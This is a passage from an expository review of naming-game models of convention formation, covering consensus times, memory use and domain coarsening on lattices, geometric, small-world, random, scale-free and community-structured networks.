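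Castelló, Baronchelli and Loreto (2009), in *Consensus and ordering in language dynamics*, made a similar comparison with the AB-model, in which two languages compete and agents can be bilingual. In a well-mixed population, the model obeys the same equations as the naming game with two names but runs at half the speed. On a line, a speaker of one language becomes bilingual only if a neighbour speaks only the other language. A bilingual neighbour is not enough, so the border between the languages never gets wider than one agent.

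The border has width 0 half of the time and width 1 the other half, and it moves half a place in each direction with probability 1/(4N). This gives D = 1/16 = 0.0625, and simulations gave 0.062. Borders in the AB-model diffuse about 3.5 times more slowly than in the naming game, and a factor of two of this arises because the AB-model is slower in general. Regions still grow roughly as the square root of time. The N^3 scaling comes from the line, and the rules of the game affect the constant.

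### Little memory, slow agreement

Agents on a line take longer to agree than agents in a well-mixed population, but they need less memory. In a well-mixed population, an agent stores about N^0.5/2 names at the peak, which is about 16 for 1,000 agents and 500 for a million. On a line, the number does not grow with the population. When Baronchelli followed a single agent on a ring over time, the agent never stored more than two names.

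An agent can sometimes know more than two names. Suppose Ben invents a name and tells it to Cal, then hears a second name from his other neighbour. If Cal meanwhile learns a third name from further along the line and says it to Ben, Ben knows three. This happens mostly in the first few games, before regions have formed, and when two borders meet. For most of the process, only agents on a border know more than one name. There is on average half such an agent per border, so the population's excess memory shrinks along with the number of borders.

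The table puts the two populations side by side for N = 1,000.

| | Well-mixed | On a ring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate after 100 interactions | about 0.02% | about 10% |
| Names per agent at the memory peak | about 16 | rarely more than 2 |
| Growth law of the consensus time | N^1.5 ≈ 32,000 | N^3 = 1 billion |
| Estimated consensus time | about 40,000 interactions | hundreds of millions of interactions |

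By the growth laws alone, the ring is slower by a factor of N^1.5, or about four and a half orders of magnitude. With the estimated constants, the gap is about four orders of magnitude. The ring saves about one order of magnitude in memory. Both gaps widen with the population, but the gap in time widens much faster. For a million agents, the ring uses about 250 times less memory, but by the growth laws alone its consensus time is a billion times longer.

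Both effects occur because each agent has only two partners. Agents have few names to remember and agree quickly with each partner, but a name can reach distant agents only as the border of its region moves past everyone in between. Dall'Asta and colleagues describe the same trade-off for lattices in general, though it is less extreme in two or more dimensions. A few links between distant agents are enough to remove most of the delay.

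The delay in reaching consensus matters less if agents only need to understand their neighbours. On a ring of 1,000 agents, 98 per cent of games succeed after a million interactions, long before consensus. But two agents from opposite sides of the ring would almost certainly use different names if they met at that point.

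## Agents on a grid or scattered over a plane

In a row of agents, the border between two regions is a single point that wanders at random. On a square grid, the border is a line of agents, and where it curves it tends to move towards the inside of the curve, which straightens it and makes small regions vanish. Agents on a grid also agree much sooner than the same number of agents in a row, because opposite sides of the grid are closer together than the ends of the row.

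### From one dimension to four

A row has one dimension and a square grid has two. On a lattice with d dimensions, each agent has 2d neighbours, and N agents fill a space N^(1/d) places across. In simulations of the grid, Baronchelli and colleagues found that regions grow by the same law as on a line, to a typical width of (t/N)^0.5 after t interactions. Consensus requires a region as wide as the whole lattice:

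(t/N)^0.5 = N^(1/d), so t = N^(1+2/d)

The table applies this law to 10,000 agents, without the constants in front.

| Population | Neighbours per agent | Places across | Growth law | Value for N = 10,000 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 2 | 10,000 | N^3 | 1 trillion | border calculation and simulations |
| Square grid | 4 | 100 | N^2 | 100 million | scaling argument and simulations |
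| Three-dimensional lattice | 6 | about 22 | N^(5/3) | 4.6 million | scaling argument and simulations |
| Four-dimensional lattice | 8 | 10 | N^1.5 | 1 million | scaling argument only |
| Well-mixed | 9,999 | 1 | N^1.5 | 1 million | partial proof and simulations |

In four dimensions, the law gives the same exponent as for a well-mixed population. Baronchelli and colleagues therefore suggest that four is the upper critical dimension, at and above which the spatial arrangement no longer affects the exponent. They did not simulate a four-dimensional lattice.

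The two populations would also reach N^1.5 in different ways. Dall'Asta points out that in a well-mixed population the exponent comes from the long build-up of names before memory peaks. On a lattice, memory peaks after only about N√d interactions, and the rest of the time is spent merging regions. In four dimensions, this merging takes about as long as a well-mixed population needs to accumulate names and settle on one.

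### How an island disappears

Borders in the naming game behave as if they had surface tension, which pulls a drop of water into the shape with the smallest surface. Curved borders straighten, and a border that forms a closed loop shrinks until the region inside is gone. Physicists call this surface tension "effective" because it results from the number of neighbours on each side of the border rather than from a force.

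Suppose 100 agents in a 10-by-10 square use A, and everyone around them uses B. Each of the four corner agents has two neighbours who use B, and each of the other 32 agents on the edge has one. Outside the square, 40 agents who use B each have one neighbour who uses A.

In the voter model, an agent copies a random neighbour, so its chance of switching is the share f of its neighbours who use the other name. In the naming game, an agent must first hear the other name, which happens at a rate proportional to f. It then knows both names until an interaction makes it drop one, and that interaction is with a user of the other name with probability f. If its neighbours' names don't change in the meantime, the switching rate is proportional to f^2. The table multiplies these rates by the number of agents, again leaving out constants.

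| Agents | Number | f | Voter model: number × f | Naming game: number × f^2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corners of the island | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rest of its edge | 32 | 1/4 | 8 | 2 |
| All switches from A to B | 36 | | 10 | 3 |
| Switches from B to A, just outside | 40 | 1/4 | 10 | 2.5 |

In the voter model, gains and losses cancel. In the naming game, the island loses 0.5 more than it gains, because corner agents switch four times as often as other edge agents, rather than twice as often. A 20-by-20 island loses 5.5 and gains 5, so the net loss is again 0.5. An island therefore loses area at a roughly constant rate whatever its size, and an island twice as wide lasts four times as long.

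Dall'Asta tested this on a 400-by-400 grid where agents inside a circle of radius 100 started with one name and all others started with another. The circle's area shrank at a constant rate, although this was a single run. The same behaviour appears when agents are scattered irregularly over a plane. In *Opinion Dynamics and Influencing on Random Geometric Graphs* (2014), the border between two names moves at a speed proportional to its curvature. A circle with half the radius has twice the curvature but half the circumference, so it loses area at the same rate.

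Dall'Asta's island held about 20 per cent of the agents. With agents in a row, a name with that share would win about 20 per cent of the time, but on a large grid an island inside another region has almost no chance. Its share is not the reason, because by the same argument a disc with 60 per cent of the agents, which would also fit on the grid, would shrink too. In a large well-mixed population, a name with that majority would almost certainly win.

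The voter model lacks surface tension. Dornic, Chaté and colleagues (2001), in *Critical Coarsening without Surface Tension*, followed a bubble of one opinion with a radius of 180 sites. The bubble did not shrink. Its edge became rougher until the rough zone was about as wide as the bubble's original radius, and the bubble fell apart. In the two-dimensional voter model, the share of neighbours who disagree falls only as 1/ln t, so it halves between time 10,000 and time 100 million. With surface tension and domains growing as t^0.5, it would fall by a factor of 100 over the same period.

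The difference arises because agents go through a step of knowing both names. Dall'Asta and Galla (2008), in *Algebraic coarsening in voter models with intermediate states*, added one intermediate state to the voter model, which an agent must pass through before it switches. Islands then shrank, and the share of agents in the intermediate state fell as a power of time, with an exponent between −0.45 and −0.5. Versions with up to 14 states in total gave similar results. *Effective surface-tension in the noise-reduced voter model* also reports surface tension, in a model where agents have no intermediate opinion but switch only after repeated encounters with the other opinion.

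### Stripes

Surface tension does not move a straight border. If a region forms a stripe across the whole grid, both of its borders are straight, so surface tension does not shrink it.

Straight borders between regions can stop the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet in which every site points up or down, from becoming uniform. At zero temperature, a site flips only if it then agrees with at least as many neighbours as before. A site beside a straight border agrees with three neighbours and disagrees with one, so it never flips, and a stripe with straight borders is permanent. Barros, Krapivsky and Redner (2009), in *Freezing into Stripe States in Two-Dimensional Ferromagnets*, calculated that a large square grid with a random start freezes into stripes with probability 0.339 if its opposite edges are joined, and 0.356 if they are not. In their simulations, the layout of the regions after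 200 steps already predicted the final state more than 99.8 per cent of the time. In three dimensions, large systems practically never become uniform. *Fate of Zero-Temperature Ising Ferromagnets* reports that they typically end up moving forever among states in which some sites keep flipping back and forth.

In the naming game, stripes delay consensus but cannot prevent it. An agent beside a straight border can learn the other name from its one neighbour across it, then settle on that name in another game with the same neighbour. This is rare, but it makes the borders wander until they meet.

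Castelló and colleagues started the game with two names distributed at random and found that about a third of runs ended up in stripes, close to the share in the Ising model. They also ran 5,000 simulations that began with two equal stripes on a 64-by-64 grid. After an initial period, the chance that a run was still split fell by a factor of about 2.7 for every 12,000 × N interactions, where N is the number of agents. This is about 49 million interactions, or 24,000 games per agent. Nearly all games succeed while the stripes last, because their two straight borders separate only about 1.6 per cent of neighbouring pairs.

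Stripes should be less common when agents invent their own names because, as Castelló and colleagues note, one region is usually much larger than the other by the time only two names are left. But stripes do still form. Lipowska and Lipowski (2013), in *Phase transition and fast agreement in Naming Game*, simulated grids with up to about 500 agents on a side, compared with 100 in the earlier simulations that supported the N^2 law. The average number of interactions needed to reach consensus grew as N^2.3. When they discarded the runs with horizontal or vertical stripes, it grew as N^2.1. Their test missed diagonal stripes, which may explain part of the remaining difference from N^2.

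Increasing the population from 10,000 to 250,000 agents multiplies the consensus time by 625 under the N^2 law and by almost 1,700 at the measured rate. The gap may widen in still larger populations. Longer borders diffuse more slowly because many agents along a border must switch before it moves as a whole. Lipowska and Lipowski cite an argument that a stripe on an L-by-L grid should last for about L^3 units of N interactions, or N^2.5 interactions in total. If a fixed share of runs forms stripes, these runs will eventually dominate the average consensus time, while a typical run without stripes still takes about N^2 interactions.

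In three dimensions, the borders of a "stripe" are whole sheets of agents, and these borders move even more slowly. Lipowska and Lipowski found that consensus time in three dimensions probably grows faster than any power of the population size. If so, the N^(5/3) law fails for large three-dimensional populations.

In another version of the game, agents who know several names speak more often than others. The grid still reaches consensus when these agents are up to about 28 times as likely to speak. Above that threshold, many names persist, scattered over the whole grid instead of forming regions, and the time to consensus probably grows exponentially with the size of the grid. Agreement is fastest at the threshold, where it takes about N^1.8 interactions and one name's users seem to link up across the entire grid before stripes can form.

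### Agents scattered over a plane

Real populations are rarely arranged on a regular grid. In *Naming Games in Two-Dimensional and Small-World-Connected Random Geometric Networks*, Lu, Korniss and Szymanski (2011) placed up to 5,000 agents at random points in a square and linked every pair within a fixed distance of each other. The network models wireless sensors that need a shared name or key and can reach only nearby sensors. Its average degree is the density of agents times the area of the circle each agent can reach. Below an average degree of about 4.5, such a network consists of many small, separate pieces, each of which could keep its own name forever. Lu and colleagues used average degrees of about 12 and 50.

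In a version of the game adapted to radio signals, a speaker says a name to all its neighbours at once, and each neighbour reacts as in the ordinary game. If at least one of them already knew the name, the speaker deletes its other names. One unit of time is an average of one broadcast per agent. Because the first broadcasts give names to whole neighbourhoods, the agents invent roughly N/(k + 1) names, where N is the number of agents and k is the average degree. With 1,000 agents and an average degree of 12, that is about 77 names, compared with about 500 in the ordinary game.

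As on a grid, small regions form quickly and then slowly merge. The number of different names fell as t^−0.74, although it should fall as 1/t if the width of regions grows as t^0.5. Over a 100-fold increase in time, the number of names therefore drops by a factor of about 30 instead of 100. Lu and colleagues suspect that their networks were too small. Ordinary simulations of the Potts model, a relative of the Ising model with many possible states, also gave exponents that were too low, and more refined methods later raised them to the expected value. Lu and colleagues could not rule out that the irregular placement of agents slows the growth of regions. But Lipowska and Lipowski also found slower growth than expected on a perfectly regular grid, with widths growing as t^0.43, so irregular placement need not account for the whole gap.

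Measured in units of N broadcasts, the consensus time grew as N^1.10 for a degree of 12 and N^1.07 for a degree of 50. The total number of broadcasts therefore grew as about N^2.1, close to the N^2 law for the grid. Raising the degree hardly changed the exponent, but for a fixed number of agents the time fell with the degree k as k^−2.6, so agreement was about 40 times as fast at a degree of 50 as at 12.

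Consensus time varied widely between runs. Its standard deviation grew at the same rate as its average, so the consensus time of a single run does not become more predictable in larger populations. In an earlier version of the study, *Naming Games in Spatially-Embedded Random Networks*, Lu, Korniss and Szymanski attribute this to the last stage, when a single border is left and wanders about, and not to the irregular layout of the network.

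Most of the broadcasts are also unnecessary, because agents inside a region already agree with all their neighbours and know it. Only agents at the borders need to keep speaking. Lu and colleagues estimate that limiting broadcasts to these agents would cut the total from about N^2.08 to about N^1.68. For N = 5,000, that is roughly 30 times fewer broadcasts, if the constants are similar.

Finally, they added a few links between randomly chosen agents anywhere in the square. With p such links per agent, the consensus time grew as N^0.31/p^0.79, as long as the network had many long links in total. Doubling the population then lengthens the time by about 24 per cent, compared with 114 per cent without long links. Doubling the number of long links shortens it by about 42 per cent. Early on, the long links slightly slow the merging of regions, because borders get stuck near them. The speed-up comes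 later, once a typical region is about as wide as the distance between neighbouring long links.

### Agents who move

Agents can also meet new partners by moving. In *Consensus in networks of mobile communicating agents*, Baronchelli and Díaz-Guilera (2011) let agents wander over a continuous plane and play with others within range. The range and how far the agents moved both affected how the consensus time grew with the population.

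Whether movement helps a population agree also depends on who moves. In *Evolution toward linguistic coherence in naming game with migrating agents*, Lipowska and Lipowski (2021) put agents on a square grid with some empty sites. In each step, a randomly chosen agent picks one of the four neighbouring sites. With probability d, it tries to move there, succeeding only if the site is empty. With probability 1 − d, it plays the naming game with the agent at that site, if there is one.

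If all agents can move, regions merge as they do on a full grid. The share of agents who knew more than one name fell as about t^−0.45 with or without movement. This held even when agents occupied only 1 per cent of the sites and tried to move 99 times as often as they tried to play. A global convention is therefore expected, and movement carries names across the gaps.

The outcome is very different if only agents who know several names may move. These agents stand mostly at the borders between regions. They leave empty sites there when they move, and they stop moving once they settle on one name. The table compares the cases.

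| Who may move | Share of sites occupied | Probability d of trying to move | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 1% to 100% | up to 0.99 | regions merge towards one name |
| Nobody | 80% | 0 | regions merge, but more slowly than on a full grid |
| Only agents with several names | 80% | 0.001 to 0.1 | islands with one name each, larger when d is small |
| Only agents with several names | 30% | 0.8 to 0.95 | islands with one name each, larger when d is large |
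| Only agents with several names | 30% | 0.999 | most agents share one name |

The effect of d on island size reverses between 80 and 30 per cent occupancy. When more than about 59 per cent of sites are occupied, most agents belong to one connected cluster. Without movement, that cluster would slowly settle on one name, but movement breaks it up before it can. Lipowska and Lipowski saw the process begin to leave its normal course at 80 per cent occupancy even with d = 0.0001, and they suspect that any movement is enough. At 30 per cent, the agents start in small, separate clusters, so islands would form even without movement. Movement brings more agents together before they settle, which makes the islands larger.

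At 30 per cent occupancy, the average island size appeared to grow without limit as d approached about 0.995, and above that value one name came to dominate. In a run with d = 0.999 on a 200-by-200 grid, this happened after about 85,000 units of time (one unit is an average of one step per agent). Regions did not gradually merge beforehand, and Lipowska and Lipowski compare the takeover to a chance fluctuation in the voter model. They caution that the threshold might rise to 1 in an infinitely large population, in which case only islands would remain.

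The islands are permanent, unlike stripes. Once every agent knows only one name, agents can no longer move, and empty sites keep users of different names apart. Every game then succeeds, because agents only meet others who use the same name.

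## Networks with random long-range links

When agents are arranged on a line or a plane, a few links between randomly chosen agents remove most of the delay in reaching consensus. In the plane simulations by Lu and colleagues, the number of broadcasts needed for N agents to reach consensus grew as about N^1.3 with such links, compared with about N^2.1 without them. The gain is larger on a ring, where agreement takes on the order of N^3 interactions without random links. If all links are random, regions with their own conventions never grow beyond a few agents.

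### Rewiring a ring

Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz published the standard model of a network with random long-range links in 1998. It starts from a ring in which each agent has links to its 2m nearest neighbours, m on each side. Each of an agent's m clockwise links then stays in place with probability 1 − p. Otherwise its far end moves to an agent chosen at random, and the link becomes a shortcut. At p = 0 the network is a plain ring, and near p = 1 it resembles a random network. In between, it is a small-world network, in which any two agents are only a few steps apart although most links are still local. The model needs m to be at least 2, because rewiring a ring with one neighbour on each side could break it into separate pieces.

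Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues, in *Agreement dynamics on small-world networks*, simulated the naming game on rings with eight neighbours per agent, 1,000 to 100,000 agents and values of p up to 0.08. At first, regions grow as on a plain ring, to a typical length of (t/N)^0.5 after t interactions. Shortcuts are typically about 1/p places apart, so they make little difference while regions are much shorter than that. Regions reach this length when

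(t/N)^0.5 = 1/p, so t = N/p^2

This is the crossover time. From then on, each region has shortcuts to other parts of the ring, and Dall'Asta and colleagues expected the population to behave like a well-mixed one and to agree in about N^1.5 interactions. In the simulations, the consensus time grew as N^1.4 and fell as p^−1.4, with a margin of 0.1 on each exponent. The two results combine into one formula, again without the constant in front:

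consensus time ≈ (N/p)^1.4

If p is about 1/N, the ring has only a few shortcuts, so agreement should take about as long as on a plain ring. The formula then gives N^2.8, which agrees with the plain ring's N^3 within the margins of error. Lu and colleagues made the same check on the plane. At p = 1/N, their N^0.31/p^0.79 broadcasts per agent become N^1.10, exactly the growth they measured without long links.

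The crossover comes sooner on a plane than on a ring. If one agent in 100 has a long link, these agents are about 100 places apart on a ring and about ten apart on a plane. Regions whose width grows as the square root of time take 10,000 units of N interactions to grow 100 places wide and 100 units to grow ten places wide.

### A worked example with 10,000 agents

With 10,000 agents and p = 0.01, the typical distance between shortcuts is of order 100 agents, so the crossover comes after 10,000 × 100^2 = 100 million interactions. Consensus comes after (10,000/0.01)^1.4, or about 250 million. On a plain ring, by the N^3 law, consensus takes a trillion interactions, 4,000 times as many.

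The table shows the formulas' results for other values of p. It includes the number of shortcuts because a ring with eight neighbours per agent has 40,000 links.

| p | Shortcuts | Region length at the crossover | Crossover (interactions) | Consensus (interactions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | about 400 | 100 | 100 million | 250 million |
| 0.02 | about 800 | 50 | 25 million | 95 million |
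| 0.04 | about 1,600 | 25 | 6.3 million | 36 million |
| 0.08 | about 3,200 | 12.5 | 1.6 million | 14 million |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates. At p = 0.01, for example, the 400 shortcuts have 800 ends, so there is one about every 12 agents instead of every 100. But a shortcut is only one of an agent's roughly eight links, which weakens its effect on the agent. Simulations support the crossover formula. When Dall'Asta and colleagues plotted region size times p against tp^2/N, the curves for different values of p coincided around the crossover.

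At the crossover, the 10,000 agents form about 100 regions of 100 agents each. On a plain ring, a region would have to become 100 times longer to fill the ring, which would take 10,000 times as long as all the growth so far. With shortcuts, the rest of the process takes only about 1.5 times as long as the growth before the crossover.

Agents need little memory throughout, because the total number of names they remember peaks at a value proportional to N, as on a plain ring. Near the crossover, only agents at the borders know more than one name. There are about Np borders, or 100 in the example, so about one agent in 100 remembers an extra name.

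### Why shortcuts hold borders back

Shortcuts slow agreement at first, then speed it up. In the simulations, from around the crossover onward, regions grew more slowly than on a plain ring, and a larger p slowed them more. Dall'Asta and colleagues attribute this to borders getting stuck near shortcuts.

A simplified case shows how a border gets stuck. Suppose Fay has three neighbours, one on each side in the ring and one far away at the other end of a shortcut. Fay, the neighbour on the right and the distant neighbour all use A. The neighbour on the left uses B, so the border is just to Fay's left. Under the rough rule from the island on the grid, an agent switches at a rate proportional to f^2, where f is the share of its neighbours who use the other name. Fay therefore switches to B at a rate of 1/9. After that switch, two of Fay's three neighbours still use A, so Fay switches back at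 a rate of 4/9, four times as high. Without the shortcut, both rates would be 1/4. The shortcut therefore tends to keep the border on Fay's left.

Dall'Asta's doctoral thesis describes such an agent as a branching point, where a border touches more than one region at once and waits longer on average before its next step. The wait should be longer if the agent has more neighbours. Dall'Asta did not calculate the wait, because even an agent with three neighbours allows too many border configurations.

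In the Ising model at zero temperature, a site never flips if it would then agree with fewer neighbours, so the border could not pass Fay while the distant neighbour used A. The Ising model can therefore freeze in a disordered state on small-world networks. In the naming game, Fay can still hear B twice in a row from the left neighbour and switch. Long-range links delay borders, but Dall'Asta and colleagues never saw them stop a border permanently.

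### Why the end comes sooner

On a plain ring, the way a border moves does not depend on how many agents use the names on either side, so a popular name has no advantage. Shortcuts give it one, because the agent at the far end of a shortcut could be anywhere on the ring and so uses a given name with a probability roughly equal to that name's share of the population. If 40 per cent of agents use A and no other name has more than 5 per cent, a shortcut at a border between A and another name is at least eight times as likely to lead to a user of A as to a user of its rival. As A gains agents, more shortcuts lead to its users, so its lead grows in the same self-reinforcing way as in a well-mixed population.

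The shortcuts that slow the borders between regions also speed up the final agreement on one name. While many names are about equally common, most shortcuts lead to a third name or help one side of a border as often as the other, so they mainly slow the border's movement. Once one name is ahead, they mostly help that name spread.

This also helps explain why, with larger p, the final jump to consensus starts earlier and from smaller regions, a result that Dall'Asta and colleagues found counterintuitive. Their explanation is that more shortcuts leave more agents who know several names between regions. Over time, these agents' lists become similar, and the agents settle on the same name almost together.

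Before the jump, the total number of words barely changes for a long time, though the number of different names keeps falling. This plateau is longer in larger populations. The jump becomes more abrupt as N grows, as it does in a well-mixed population.

### Networks where every link is random

As p increases, the ring matters less. In *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks*, Dall'Asta and colleagues studied two kinds of network that are not built on a ring or grid. The Erdős–Rényi network has no hubs. The Barabási–Albert network grows one agent at a time, and each newcomer links to m existing agents, chosen with probability proportional to the number of links they already have. Agents with many links therefore attract more, and some become hubs. The share of agents with k neighbours falls roughly as k^−3, so agents with 40 neighbours are about 1,000 times rarer than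 agents with four. Physicists call such a network scale-free.

The networks had 1,000 to 50,000 agents, and most had an average of four neighbours per agent. Each result was an average over 20 runs on each of 20 networks. An Erdős–Rényi network with this average degree leaves about 2 per cent of agents without links. These agents can never agree with anyone, so consensus on such a network can only mean agreement within the main connected part.

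The process has three stages on both kinds of network and begins much as it does on a lattice. The early success rate is t/E, where t is the number of interactions and E the number of links. With 10,000 agents and 20,000 links, 10 per cent of games succeed after 2,000 interactions. Most agents soon belong to a small cluster of neighbours who all use a single name. The peak in the total number of words and the time taken to reach it are both proportional to the number of agents, N.

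During the plateau that follows, the total number of words and the number of clusters stay almost constant. Clusters average only a few agents, whether the network has 1,000 agents or 50,000. The success rate also stops rising for a while. Meanwhile, the number of different names falls steadily, as in the small-world simulations. The plateau lasts longer in larger networks, even when time is counted in units of N interactions.

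Finally, the number of clusters drops quickly to one, and the success rate rises to 1. The drop is steeper in larger networks.

The consensus time grew as N^(1.4 ± 0.1) on both kinds of network. Dall'Asta and colleagues found the same exponent when they changed the average degree, the clustering (how often an agent's neighbours are linked to each other) or how common hubs were.

### Why this is not coarsening

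On a line or a grid, clusters of agents that share a name grow steadily, and only agents at the borders know more than one name. On random networks, clusters hardly grow until the end, and too many agents know several names for them all to be on thin borders.

The difference arises because a cluster on a random network has almost no interior. The table gives the number of links that lead out of a connected group of agents in a much larger network.

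| Network | Neighbours per agent | Links out of a group of 100 | Links out of a group of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Square grid (group in a square) | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| Random network | 4 | about 200 | about 20,000 |

The number of links leaving a group on a random network follows from the network's lack of short loops. A group of 100 agents with four neighbours each has 400 link ends. If the group is connected and has no loops, its 99 internal links use 198 of these ends, and the other 202 lead outside. On a ring or grid, the average member is more sheltered in a larger group, but a group on a random network has about two links out for every link inside, however large it becomes, and at least two thirds of its members have a neighbour outside it.

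An agent on a random network therefore keeps hearing names from other parts of the network. Names also travel far, because any two agents are only a few steps apart. In *Microscopic activity patterns in the Naming Game*, Dall'Asta and Baronchelli assume in their equations that after the early spread of names, all agents can hear much the same names, whatever their position and number of neighbours. The process then resembles the one in a well-mixed population, where agents' lists of names slowly become more alike until one name gets ahead and takes over.

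Baronchelli's primer on consensus compares the naming game on a random network with the Moran process, a model of pure imitation in which one agent passes its state to another. Both models started with 10,000 agents, each with a different name and four random neighbours. At first the two looked similar, with names disappearing gradually in both. The naming game then jumped to consensus, as it does in a well-mixed population, while the Moran process went on losing names one by one.

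A population on a random network therefore does not stay split for long into several large regional conventions. Rival names persist during the plateau, but no large part of the network has its own name, and the disagreement shows up in many failed games. On a ring or grid, agents can succeed in nearly every game for a very long time while the population is still divided.

### Four, eight and sixteen neighbours

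Dall'Asta and colleagues also varied the average degree in networks of 10,000 agents. The table gives the number of links and, calculated from it, rough values for the early success rate (t/E) and the typical number of steps between two agents (ln N/ln k).

| Average degree k | Links | Success rate after 1,000 interactions | Steps between two agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 20,000 | 5% | about 6.6 |
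| 8 | 40,000 | 2.5% | about 4.4 |
| 16 | 80,000 | 1.25% | about 3.3 |

An agent with more neighbours takes longer to meet the same one twice, so early games fail more often and lists of names grow longer. Yet the population reaches consensus sooner. During the plateau, fewer agents have settled on a single name, but names travel between distant agents in fewer steps, so their lists become alike more quickly. The final jump is also steeper.

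The largest number of different names does not depend on the average degree. An agent invents a name only if it speaks before it has heard one, and the average number of neighbours does not affect how likely that is.

On random networks, consensus time depends only weakly on the average degree. According to Dall'Asta's thesis, it changes with the logarithm of the average degree, while the memory peak grows as a power of the average degree with an exponent below 1. The effect on consensus time is much stronger on a plane, where the time fell as k^−2.6. More neighbours on a plane mean a longer range, so names can cross regions in fewer steps, whereas on a random network names already reach every part of the population within a few steps.

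### Do these networks beat full mixing?

The exponent is 1.4 on random networks and 1.5 in a well-mixed population, but the data do not show that a few random contacts are better than being able to meet everyone.

Baronchelli gives exponents of 1.4 ± 0.1 for networks and 1.5 ± 0.1 for the well-mixed case, so the margins of error overlap. Even if the exponents are exactly 1.4 and 1.5, a network's advantage would grow only about 1.5-fold between 1,000 and 50,000 agents.

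The true exponents may also be the same. Dall'Asta and colleagues suspect a logarithmic correction, a factor that changes so slowly with N that in simulations it looks like a slightly different exponent. For example, if the true law on random networks were N^1.5/ln N, a fit between 1,000 and 50,000 agents would give an exponent of about 1.39.

The exponent does not determine the constant in front of a growth law. Small-world networks also have an exponent of about 1.4, yet with 10,000 agents and p = 0.01 the growth laws give 250 million interactions for the network and one million for a well-mixed population. On random networks of the same size, each increase in average degree between 4 and 16 made agreement faster. In a well-mixed population each agent has N − 1 neighbours, the maximum possible. If the trend continues that far, full mixing is the fastest at every size Dall'Asta and colleagues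 simulated.

Random networks need less memory than well-mixed populations. At the peak, a well-mixed population of N agents stores a total of order N^1.5 words, while a random network stores only order N. Consensus time grows about as slowly in both. Baronchelli attributes the lower memory use to the small number of neighbours and the fast consensus to the short paths between agents.

The constant matters even more in very small groups. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) uses the N^1.4 law to justify the length of its simulations with 16 language-model agents. For N = 16, the law gives about 49 interactions without the constant. The simulations could run for up to 1,600 rounds, and that limit allows for a large constant.

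### How hubs carry names

Hubs do not change the exponent, but in the direct game, where the speaker is chosen first, they mostly listen. Each agent has the same chance of being the speaker, 1/N per interaction. Its chance of being the hearer is about k/⟨k⟩ times as large, where k is its number of neighbours and ⟨k⟩ is the network average. If agents have 4 neighbours on average, a hub with 200 neighbours hears about 50 names for every one it says.

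A hub collects names from many parts of the network because its neighbours are spread across it. Dall'Asta and colleagues found that the longest list an agent stores is proportional to the square root of its number of neighbours, so a hub with 400 neighbours stores at most about ten times as many names as an agent with four. The well-mixed population fits the same rule, since each agent has N − 1 neighbours and stores at most on the order of N^0.5 names.

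A hub that mostly listens keeps adding names to its list until it hears one it already has, then deletes all the others and starts again. Suppose 100 equally common names are in circulation, the order of magnitude that Dall'Asta and Baronchelli estimate for their networks. After a success leaves the hub with one name, the chance that its list reaches 10 names before the next success is about 63 per cent. The chance is 13 per cent for 20 names and below 1 per cent for 30. The typical length grows as the square root of the number of names in circulation, much as in the birthday problem, which asks how many people must be in a room before two of them are likely to share a birthday. If the number of names among a hub's neighbours around the memory peak is proportional to the number of neighbours, the typical length also grows as the square root of the number of neighbours, which is the measured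 law.

Unlike hubs, ordinary agents speak about as often as they hear, and when they speak, the result depends on the other agent's list. Their chance of success therefore depends less on how many names they have than a hub's does. Dall'Asta and Baronchelli show that this makes the distribution of list lengths roughly exponential, so each extra name makes a list less likely by a similar factor. For hubs, the distribution follows one half of a bell curve, so very long lists are rarer.

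A hub's early games fail less often than expected from its number of neighbours. In the direct game, an interaction uses the link between agents i and j with probability (1/k_i + 1/k_j)/N, because either agent can be the speaker who picks the other. The sum in brackets is 0.5 for a link between two agents with four neighbours each, and about 0.25 for a link between one such agent and a hub with 400 neighbours. An early game on the hub's link is therefore still half as likely to be a repeat, even though the hub has 100 times as many neighbours.

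Hubs help names spread but do not determine which name wins. Agents with few neighbours invent most of the names because they are numerous and likely to speak before they hear anyone. After the memory peak, these agents drop names quickly, while the hubs as a group still have many different names in their lists. A hub seldom speaks, so it can do little to promote a particular name, and it settles only when its neighbours do. Once agents with few neighbours have eliminated most of the names, the whole network agrees quickly. The last agents to adopt the winning name are those with the fewest neighbours, because they seldom take part in a game.

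### Who comes first, speaker or hearer

In the reverse game, which picks the hearer first, hubs speak more often than they listen. The hub with 200 neighbours speaks about 50 times for each time it hears a name.

Dall'Asta and colleagues compared the two versions on a Barabási–Albert network with 10,000 agents and an average degree of 4. In the reverse game, the agents invented fewer names and agreed much faster, although they used more memory in total. A hub that mostly speaks can pass the same name to hundreds of neighbours. It also seldom learns a new name, since only hearers do, so its choice is more stable. Agents who hear a hub before they first speak do not need to invent a name.

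The same holds for pure imitation. In the voter model, the first agent picked copies the second, so hubs are mostly copied. In the Moran process, the first agent passes its state to the second, so hubs mostly receive other agents' states. Baronchelli reports that on scale-free networks, hubs speed up consensus in the voter model and slow it down in the Moran process. The two models are equivalent on networks without hubs.

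It is less clear whether the order also changes how the consensus time grows with N. Dall'Asta and colleagues state in a figure caption that both orders follow the same growth law on the Barabási–Albert network, but their main text says that the law may differ on some networks. Dall'Asta's thesis says that the laws seem to agree only in very special cases, such as a degree distribution falling as k^−3. Neither work shows the data. The N^1.4 law for scale-free networks therefore applies to the direct game, which Dall'Asta and colleagues chose because it seemed more natural for a speaker to pick a listener than the other way round.

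## Networks divided into communities, and tree-like networks

Random networks reach consensus quickly, partly because any two agents are only a few steps apart. But some networks with equally short distances stay divided for a very long time because only a few links connect one part to the rest.

### A hundred groups joined by single links

Dall'Asta and colleagues tested an extreme case in which they divided the population into 100 groups, let everyone within a group meet everyone else, and joined the groups by single links. Dall'Asta's thesis shows the result for 10,000 agents in groups of 100.

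Each group soon agreed on a name of its own. The number of different names fell to 100, one per group, and levelled off. The total number of words was about one per agent, so hardly anyone remembered a second name. This plateau lasted longer in larger populations.

On random networks, the number of different names keeps falling during the plateau. Here it did not, so Dall'Asta and colleagues call the plateau a metastable state, which is not final but lasts a very long time, and longer in larger populations.

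### One bridge, game by game

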